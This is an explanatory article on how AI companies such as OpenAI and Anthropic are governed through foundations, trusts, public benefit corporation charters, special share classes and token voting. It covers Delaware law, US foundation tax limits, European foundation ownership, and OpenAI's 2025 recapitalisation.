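# How AI Companies Are Governed by Foundations, Trusts and Decentralised Voting

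## What it means for a mission to control a company

A mission-controlled company is a business whose directors are wholly or mainly appointed by a body that exists to serve a stated purpose rather than to earn a return for investors. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that body is a charitable foundation. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it is an independent trust. In some decentralised AI networks, the holders of digital tokens vote on decisions themselves. A company's controlling body is any foundation, trust, founders' group or set of voters that can appoint and remove its directors. How much such a body can do depends mostly on ordinary company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the law of Delaware, the state where most large US companies are incorporated.

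### Shares, directors and duties

A company raises money by selling shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a portion of whatever the company pays out, but no say over daily business. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the company's affairs under a board of directors. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, points out that every US state has its own version of this rule, so shareholders do not run the business they own, contrary to common belief. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, can usually remove them, and must approve certain large transactions.

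Directors owe fiduciary duties, legal obligations to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, divides these into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty requires good faith and forbids self-dealing. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts typically find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act carefully and in good faith, the business judgment rule applies, and judges will not second-guess the decision even if it turned out badly.

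That rule gives an ordinary board wide discretion. Directors who delay a product for more safety testing can defend the delay as good for the company in the long run, and a court will probably not intervene. But the rule does not ensure that anyone will insist on the delay. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced its trust. Only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and directors are often paid in shares, so the main pressures on a board all favour the shareholders' financial interest.

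### Separating votes from profits

The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a charter create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives Facebook, Google and Twitter as examples of companies whose founders received shares with ten votes each, while the public received shares with one vote or none.

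A share combines two kinds of rights that a company's charter can separate. Control rights let the holder elect directors or vote on major decisions. Economic rights give the holder a claim on profits, dividends and the proceeds of a sale. Founders who hold shares with ten votes each usually also have a lot of their own money at stake. A mission-controlled company can go further and give control to a holder with no economic claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes the trust's Class T shares, which elect a majority of the board but carry no economic rights. It also describes Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, which have the same economic rights as the shares the public buys but no vote except where the law requires one.

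A percentage of ownership is a poor guide to control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company's equity after a reorganisation in October 2025, yet it appoints all of that company's directors and can replace them at any time. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, concluded from the 26% that the nonprofit's board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but that figure measures the Foundation's economic rights. It is fair to ask whether the Foundation is free in practice to use its power of appointment, but this cannot be determined from the size of its stake.

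### A worked example

Suppose a Delaware company has seven directors. It has 100 ordinary shares, each with one vote and an equal claim on profits, and one special share held by a trust. The special share elects four directors and has no economic rights. The ordinary shares elect the other three. An investor buys 60 of the ordinary shares.

The investor now has a right to 60% of every dividend, and to 60% of what is left for shareholders if the company is sold. Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win, so the investor's 60 votes beat the other holders' 40 for all three ordinary seats. The investor fills only two of those seats if the charter provides for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. The other holders can then give one person 40 × 3 = 120 votes. To win all three seats, the investor would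 need more than 120 votes for each of its three candidates, or more than 360 in total, but it has only 60 × 3 = 180.

An investor in this position would find it hard to undo the arrangement. Under the Delaware Code, only the class of shares that elects a director can remove that director without cause, so the investor cannot remove the trust's four directors without cause. Changing the charter takes two steps under the Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. First, the board, where the trust's appointees hold a majority, must propose the change. Then the shareholders vote, and any class whose special rights the change would harm votes on it separately. The trust can therefore block a change that would harm its special rights, even if its own directors side with the investor.

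The trust's power is also limited. It cannot order the company to hold back a product. It picks four of the seven directors, but those four owe the same fiduciary duties as the other three and may come to disagree with the trust. If one of them sides with the investor's three directors, the trust loses the vote and can only replace that director afterwards.

### Five forms that can carry a mission

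A charity, which in the American cases is a tax-exempt nonprofit corporation, has no shareholders. Its board members may not take a share of its earnings, as Ebrahim explains, and most charities must file yearly forms on their mission, activities and finances, which the tax authority makes public. A charity can own a business whose outside investors can take profits but typically get no seat on the charity's board and no vote on its members. The charity can therefore control the business while outside investors fund the work.

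A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholder returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Shareholders still choose the directors, and the public has no claim of its own, because directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

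The first court ruling on these duties came in July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the form. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case, in which shareholders of a private PBC sued over a financing that would raise a group of investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control, and he dismissed the claims. Informed and disinterested directors meet their duties as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. That standard helps protect a board that puts its mission ahead of the price, but it also seems to protect a board that considers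 its mission carefully and then gives it very little weight.

In a trust, trustees hold property, which can consist of shares, under binding instructions. The instructions usually name beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, which leaves open who will enforce that aim. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a lawyers' account of the best-known AI example, describes trustees who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing number of directors.

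An enterprise foundation owns or controls an operating company. Copenhagen Business School's *Introduction to Enterprise Foundations* lists Novo Nordisk, Maersk and Carlsberg among the Danish examples, and IKEA, Bosch and Rolex among those elsewhere. It describes such companies as more stable and financially conservative than others, and more willing to invest in research. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) note in *Enterprise Foundations* that the form has recently attracted attention as a way to protect a company's purpose. Enterprise foundations offer the longest record of large companies prospering under owners with no personal profit motive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the US, judges the model financially sustainable but warns that it needs good governance, which is not guaranteed. It is doubtful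 how far this record applies to AI companies. Financial caution suits them less well than it suits a brewer, because they must commit to years of computing capacity in advance.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions by vote. Software records the votes and partly carries out the decisions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. The voters usually hold tokens, tradable digital units that can carry voting power, a claim on rewards, or both. Under stake-weighted voting, each participant's voting power is proportional to the tokens they commit. Power can spread across many holders, with no single board for anyone to capture. But a DAO's mission lasts only as long as the voters want it to, and an investor who buys and commits 60% of the tokens gets at least 60% of the votes. The special share in the worked example prevents an investor from gaining control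 this way.

### Why AI companies want this, and why it is hard to keep

Founders of AI companies fear that the pursuit of profit will override safety or the public good when the stakes are high. Anthropic explains the concern through externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction to people who had no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expects the default rules to serve outsiders less well as externalities grow, and it thinks AI may create larger ones than any earlier technology, before laws catch up. It thought the PBC form was not enough, because the form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public. Anthropic does not expect its trust to interfere in everyday business, where it finds that mission and profit mostly agree. The trust is meant for extreme cases,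 such as when careful testing for catastrophic risks would prevent the company from being first to market.

This is a good argument for having some check on the board, but a weaker one for any particular check. Trustees with no financial stake have no profit motive to cut corners, but they also lose no money if they are inattentive or too friendly with management. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to others.

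The harder problem is keeping the mission in control while raising money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models. Ebrahim reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. Later investors made OpenAI's structure a condition of their funding. A $6.6 billion round in late 2024 was to turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company.

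Anthropic's needs are similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised before the company listed on the stock market. In the November 2026 listing, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Without the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, the listing raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for the rocket company SpaceX in June, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Yet Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus in putting the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The share sale covers about a tenth of that, and revenue or further fundraising has to cover the rest.

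Investors do not always demand control in return. Those who bought Anthropic's shares accepted a trust that elects most of the board, and buyers of its Class N shares accepted having almost no vote. But a company short of cash has less bargaining power. The investor in the worked example cannot seize a fourth seat, but can offer the next round of money on condition that the trust gives up its special share. The trustees might reasonably prefer a weaker mission to a bankrupt company. Delaware's rules prevent such a change without the trust's consent, but they offer little help if the trust feels compelled to agree.

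### Five questions to ask of any structure

1. **Who appoints the directors?** Counting seats is not enough, because a Delaware charter can give one director more votes than another. The question also applies one level up. If management picks the trustees or the foundation's board, they are a weak check on management.

2. **Who can change that rule?** The figure to look for is the override threshold, the share of votes needed to change or abolish a controlling body's powers without its consent. Anthropic built such a route into its trust on purpose, so that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could correct a failed experiment.

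3. **Who pays?** Whoever supplies the next round of capital has bargaining power that may not appear in the charter. It matters, too, who pays the overseers and their staff.

4. **What can outsiders see?** A charity's tax forms and a listed company's filings are public. A Delaware PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

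5. **Who can sue?** To enforce a PBC's balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If the company in the worked example were a private PBC, the investor with 60 shares could bring a case. The trust, with one share out of 101, would fall short on a plain count of shares, and a member of the public with none could not sue on this ground at all.

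## Choosing a legal form and writing the mission into it

A founder who wants a company to keep its mission has to decide which document will state the mission and who must agree to any change. A public benefit corporation (PBC) states its mission in its charter, which the board and shareholders can amend. A charity that owns a company states the mission in its own founding document, which the company's shareholders cannot change, but US tax law limits how much of a company some charities may own. Danish and German law let a foundation control a company indefinitely, and a few large companies have operated this way for more than a century.

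### What goes into a Delaware charter

The charter of a Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines this as a positive effect, or a reduced negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Its examples range from artistic to technological effects, so almost any business could name one. Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed the company to responsible development of AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's safety ratings of AI companies, gives the later wording as "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

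Neither phrase seems to clearly rule out any product launch. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to matter legally. They argue that the form is distinguished mainly by the duty to name a purpose, because shareholders keep control as in any other company.

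A founder could write a narrower commitment, such as to test each new model for catastrophic risks before release and publish the results. A court could tell whether the company had done that. But narrow wording dates quickly in this field, and a commitment that suited the models of 2021 might be useless now. A broad purpose with a few procedural duties, such as testing and reporting, is probably a better compromise, because these duties do not depend on a particular technology.

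The directors' balancing duty is weaker than it appears. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to strike the balance is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with a large holding can weigh the share price against the mission and still count as disinterested.

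Most of these rules are defaults, and a founder can tighten several of them.

| Subject | Delaware's default | What the company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | One or more specific benefits, in wording as broad as the founders like | Narrower wording or particular duties |
| Failure to balance | Not disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict | A charter clause that treats it as either |
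| Benefit statement | At least every two years, to shareholders only | Yearly or public statements, an outside standard, certification |
| Leaving the form | Board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares | A higher vote, which only the same higher vote can repeal |
| Suing over the balance | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million's worth in a listed company if that is less | No option in the PBC statute |

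The benefit statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards and also writes the assessment, an outside standard is the most useful of the optional additions.

### How easily a company can leave

Delaware has made it much easier for companies to stop being public benefit corporations since it created the form in 2013. Converting in either direction at first required the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares, which fell to two-thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020 (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*). Companies can now drop the public benefit by the same procedure as most other charter amendments.

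This leaves a gap in the protection of the trust in the earlier worked example, which holds one special share that elects four of seven directors. An amendment deleting the public benefit would probably not alter the trust's right to elect those directors, so the trust would get no separate class vote on it. The investor with 60 of the 100 ordinary shares has enough votes to pass the amendment, so the mission would depend on the trust's four directors refusing to propose it.

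A charter can close the gap by requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds or 80% of the votes, but few do. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on US stock markets by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed for acquisitions. Only four required a supermajority to end PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers clearly knew about supermajority requirements but had not used them to protect the mission.

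Nine of the 19 companies had shares with unequal votes, which can keep a founder in control and so protect the mission for as long as the founder believes in it. Dammann also found that law firms with more experience of such listings wrote stronger commitments, and he argues that legislators should wait to see which charter terms work before tightening the statute. That is reasonable advice for legislators, but a founder drafting a charter today has less reason to wait, since a supermajority clause is easiest to get before outside investors have votes. However, a two-thirds rule lets anyone with just over a third of the votes block an improvement to the mission as well as its removal.

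Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on this legal form, calls these statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, arguing that the statutes at best help companies that already want to behave responsibly.

### Do benefit corporations report?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a private Delaware PBC has sent its shareholders the required statement, or even find a list of such companies. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), a yearly survey from New York University's Grunin Center, verified close to 7,000 benefit corporations across 13 US jurisdictions but found no comprehensive public list for Delaware. Chen and Mezzanotti compiled their own list from the state's Division of Corporations. At the end of 2024, it included 5,588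 PBCs and 513 companies in a related form.

The evidence on reporting therefore comes mainly from places with stricter rules than Delaware's. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) covers 123 benefit corporations formed by 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, four states that required public reports. In July 2014, Murray searched every page of each company's website and contacted the companies that had no report there. He did this within a week so that companies would not hear about the study and publish late reports. Twenty-three companies had closed or merged, and eight of the 100 still active had a report. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to have one.

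These were young companies, some without any revenue, and many may not have known about the duty. But a larger study five years later was hardly more encouraging. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, checked the websites of 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. The excellent reports came from companies that already had a focus on social responsibility or a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental performance. (A "B Corp" is a company with B Lab's certificate, whatever its legal form. A benefit corporation is a legal form, and needs no certificate.)

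It is less clear whether certification itself improves reporting. *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026) developed a five-dimension scale of report quality and used a language model to score every benefit report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. It found that B Lab certification made reports longer and better. *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (Riso, 2025) found that Italian reports were generally low in quality and that certification and other outside checks had little effect. The two studies used different scales and covered different legal systems, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other. Neither study gives much reason to trust a report just because the law required it.

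Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, recommends that early-stage startups keep their first benefit reports simple and include only what compliance requires. That is sensible for a company of ten people, but an AI company that grows to thousands of staff within a few years could easily continue the practice after its size no longer justifies it. The charter or bylaws should therefore set a date or a size at which yearly public reports begin.

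### What venture investors make of the form

Chen and Mezzanotti matched Delaware's register against records of venture capital deals. Among startups incorporated between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of the public benefit corporations (PBCs) raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of the others. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points, still large, when they excluded companies that had converted later and compared startups of the same year, industry and state. Standard finance theory predicts that investors will avoid PBCs, because their directors may put other goals ahead of returns.

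The timing of conversions counts against the idea that investors merely put up with the form because the best startups happen to choose it. The researchers found 943 companies that had become PBCs after starting out as something else, 372 of which had also raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of those 372 converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors usually had the power to block the conversion.

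Investors' own values seem to explain much of the pattern. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with a stated social aim. More than 20 US states have restricted public pension funds' ability to consider anything but financial returns. After a state did so, the PBC share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.2%.

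The PBC form does not appear to deter investors, which helps founders raise money. Investor acceptance is much weaker evidence that the form protects a mission. Investors may accept it because they share the company's aims or know that a majority vote can undo it. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, also found growing acceptance among venture investors but suspected that PBC status was a secondary factor in their decisions.

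Few AI companies are nonprofits or benefit corporations, although some famous ones are. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris counted four among 96 US generative-AI startups.

### The American limit on foundation ownership

A charity seems to protect a mission better than a company does, since it has no shareholders who could vote the mission away. American tax law treats charities differently depending on where their money comes from. A public charity has broad support, and under a common test at least a third of that support must come from the public. A charity that fails such tests, typically because one family or company funds it, is a private foundation.

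Section 4943 of the US Internal Revenue Code limits a private foundation to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its "disqualified persons" own. These include donors, their relatives and the businesses they control (Schmalbeck, 2024). The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party has effective control of the company. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, Congress passed the rule in 1969 because people were keeping control of their businesses by giving them to their own foundations.

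A foundation may hold non-voting shares without that cap, provided its disqualified persons own no more than 20% of the votes. The law thus allows a private foundation to take most of a company's profits with little say in how the company earns them. A mission-controlled company needs a foundation that controls how it operates, even if the foundation takes little of the profit.

A foundation cannot avoid the limit by using special share classes. In the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation that owns half the shares of a class carrying 60% of a company's votes is treated as holding 30% of the voting stock. By that method, a share that elects four of seven directors would count as about 57% of the voting stock.

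Suppose a founder gives a private foundation 60% of a company that is worth $1 billion and has one class of shares. The foundation has five years to cut its stake to 20%, and the tax authority can allow another five for unusually large and complex gifts. If the foundation still holds the excess 40% after that, worth $400 million, it owes a tax of 10% of that value, or $40 million, for each year. If it has not sold the excess by the end of the legal correction period, it owes a second tax of 200%, or $800 million.

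Congress added an exception in 2018, with the food company Newman's Own in mind. A private foundation may keep a company if it owns all of the voting stock and did not buy any of its stake. The company must pay all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from a reasonable reserve for the business. The founding donors and their families may not work for the company or sit on its board, and most of the foundation's board must be independent of the company. The exception suits a food company with steady profits but is close to useless for an AI developer, which would have to keep its founder out of the business and could offer investors neither votes nor dividends.

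Public charities are generally exempt from the limit, but it does apply to some charities that exist to support others and to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors use to direct gifts. Any American structure like OpenAI's therefore needs public charity status, because a private foundation that appointed all of a company's directors would be far over 20%, however small its economic stake. Keeping that status can become harder as the company succeeds. Dividends generally count as investment income, not public support, so a charity that comes to rely on one company's profits may fail the support test and become a private foundation.

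### Danish and German foundations

Denmark and Germany have no equivalent of the 20% limit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's shares but controls it with about three-quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls Carlsberg, the brewer, in a similar way. Until 2007 the foundation's rules required it to keep a majority of Carlsberg's shares. It then changed them to require only a quarter of the shares and a majority of the votes, which left the brewer free to raise money for acquisitions.

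The German examples divide money and control in other ways. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of the engineering group Bosch but has almost no say in it, because a separate trust company holds nearly all the votes. The charity spends the dividends, and people with business experience choose the management. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the optics company Zeiss, and its statute forbids it to sell. That commitment is about as firm as one can be, but it also prevents Zeiss from selling its own shares to the public, so it has had to list a subsidiary instead.

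Public authorities supervise foundations in both countries, and a Danish enterprise foundation needs official consent to change its charter. Delaware has no comparable oversight of PBCs, and its officials file charter amendments without checking whether they weaken the mission.

In the best-known research, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues used Danish company records to compare foundation-owned companies with others. They estimated that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. The foundation-owned companies also carried less debt and replaced their managers less often. Some of the gap must come from selection, because founders rarely leave a failing business to a foundation. A company can also survive for a long time without serving its mission well.

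To find out what separates good foundation owners from poor ones, Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen followed 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. They scored the distance between each foundation's board and its company's management, and found that companies with more distance performed better financially. They think this is because a more distant board sees the company much as an outside owner would. The study doesn't establish that distance caused the better performance, since successful companies may be easier to leave alone. It still supports the simple precaution of having different people run the foundation and the company.

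Novo Nordisk's foundation, by contrast, recently showed that its power over the company was real. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to replace directors. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over. But the foundation acted because the business was doing badly, as an impatient investor might also have done.

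### Proton and Mozilla.ai

Smaller technology companies have brought foundation ownership into AI. Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, announced in June 2024 that a nonprofit Proton Foundation had become its main shareholder, after its founders gave up shares. Swiss foundations have no shareholders and must follow the purpose in their founding documents, and Proton says nobody can take control of the company without the foundation's consent. The foundation was already the main shareholder when Proton launched an AI assistant, Lumo, in July 2025.

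Mozilla launched the startup Mozilla.ai in 2023 with $30 million to build trustworthy, open-source AI. The startup is one of the organisations under the Mozilla Foundation, the American charity that also owns the maker of the Firefox browser. The foundation files its taxes as a public charity, so the 20% limit does not apply to it. By late 2025 Mozilla.ai was making open-source tools for developers who build on other companies' models.

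Both cases show that a foundation can own an AI business today without unusual legal work. They are less useful for judging whether the mission would survive a need for huge sums, because neither company has had to ask investors for billions. Proton is funded mainly by subscriptions, and Mozilla.ai's initial funding would not pay for one large training run at a leading developer.

### Missions left unwritten or deleted

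DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, sought legal independence after Google bought it in 2014. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, its leaders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, including the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute now lists Google DeepMind as a for-profit company within Google.

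The founders may have been sincere, but Google owned the shares and paid for the research, so it did not have to agree. They would have had far more bargaining power in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did write a mission down and then removed it. The Future of Life Institute gives the sequence. xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outside assessment of that impact each year and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit status.

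xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024 but did not announce the change, which became public only in August 2025. It described itself in court as a benefit corporation from November 2024, when it joined the litigation against OpenAI, until at least May 2025. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the company's plan to become a public benefit corporation by naming xAI among the laboratories that already used the form, in a statement that Chen and Mezzanotti reproduce.

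Companies file charter amendments with the state, so an outsider who suspects such a change can check the filings. Willison found Anthropic's successive charters in an online folder, where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had put the copies he obtained from Delaware. Anyone who relies on a company's benefit status should order the current charter and check the date of the last amendment.

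## Control by a charitable foundation: OpenAI

OpenAI is the best-known attempt to put an AI company under a charity. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. These formal powers are strong, but their effectiveness is in doubt, mainly because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

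### From a nonprofit laboratory to a foundation

OpenAI's founding certificate, dated December 2015, set it up as a non-stock corporation, which has no shares. The certificate is included in its California charity registration papers (OpenAI, 2017). The charity's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors. The charity managed the subsidiary directly, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

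In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Under the version it announced in December, a PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. But state attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's had opened a review in October. She represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general pressed the issue, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, objected that the new company's directors would still have no overriding duty to the mission.

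The recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership claims for new shares, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission as the Foundation. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

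### What OpenAI Class N does

The Foundation's 26% stake consists of common stock, which gains or loses value like any other investor's. Its control comes from a separate class of shares, OpenAI Class N. As long as the Foundation holds that class, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them by its own vote, without calling a shareholders' meeting.

A controlling share is worth little if the company can change the rules around it. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI therefore lists six steps that OpenAI Group may not take without the Foundation's written approval:

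- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the mission in its charter
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more OpenAI Class N shares
- creating other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of OpenAI Class N.

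The second of these closes the gap in the earlier worked example, where the trust probably had no separate vote on deleting the company's public benefit. The fourth prevents an investor-friendly board from diluting the Foundation's vote by issuing more OpenAI Class N to someone else.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On a board of nine, that is three directors a year. The Foundation would choose their replacements, so shareholders could punish directors who put the mission first but could not install their own.

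### Why control would survive a sale of the 26%

The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes with OpenAI Class N and does not depend on how much equity it holds. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake at any time and still control the board. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition of nonprofit and labour groups that has pressed regulators to scrutinise OpenAI. They raise the point as a warning to investors, who might assume that the charity's influence will shrink as its stake does.

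A sale would still weaken the Foundation's protection, because its common stock makes it harder for other shareholders to remove directors. If each common share carries one vote, the other shareholders had 74% of the votes at the October 2025 percentages. If removal takes two-thirds of all votes, they would have needed about 90% of theirs (66.7 ÷ 74) to remove a director the Foundation supported, and they could not have done it without Microsoft. If the Foundation sold its stake to outside investors, two-thirds of the outside shareholders' votes would be enough. Each new issue of shares to investors also weakens this protection, but by less.

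The Foundation could also lose control by giving up OpenAI Class N. California's agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. Investors cannot force the board to give it up, but they can make doing so a condition of funding, as the investor in the worked example does.

### What the attorneys general required

California's agreement dates from 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general said the next day that she did not object to the recapitalisation. The two states set largely the same conditions.

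The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", although the law requires directors of other PBCs to balance competing interests. If a new model would bring in $1 billion but tests suggested that it could help someone attack a power grid, OpenAI Group's directors could not weigh the money against the danger, although an ordinary PBC's directors could.

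The directors could, however, still consider revenue as a means to the mission. A director might argue in good faith that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The mission is broad enough to allow either argument. So the duty rules out one kind of reason for a release but probably prevents few releases.

The duty also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which, as Bracy notes, the charter does not define. Under California's agreement, the term covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does in that role, and the company board's decisions on the same matters. It clearly includes a decision to release a model with advanced hacking skills and clearly excludes the price of a subscription. Other decisions are less clear, such as how much computing power to give to safety research or whether to sell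 a model to the military. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. Only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. People who serve on both the Foundation's and OpenAI Group's boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. It would be safer if someone who does not work for the company taught the Foundation's directors how to oversee it.

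OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This term is generous for an overseer, because a supervisory body that has to ask the company for staff and information usually has to accept what it gets.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

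- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of OpenAI Class N
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. These terms give the attorney general time and information but no veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The list does not mention a voluntary surrender of OpenAI's Class N shares, although that would probably count as a change of control.

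### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's management ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block the release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group first judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

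The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and must receive everything that the company's directors regularly receive.

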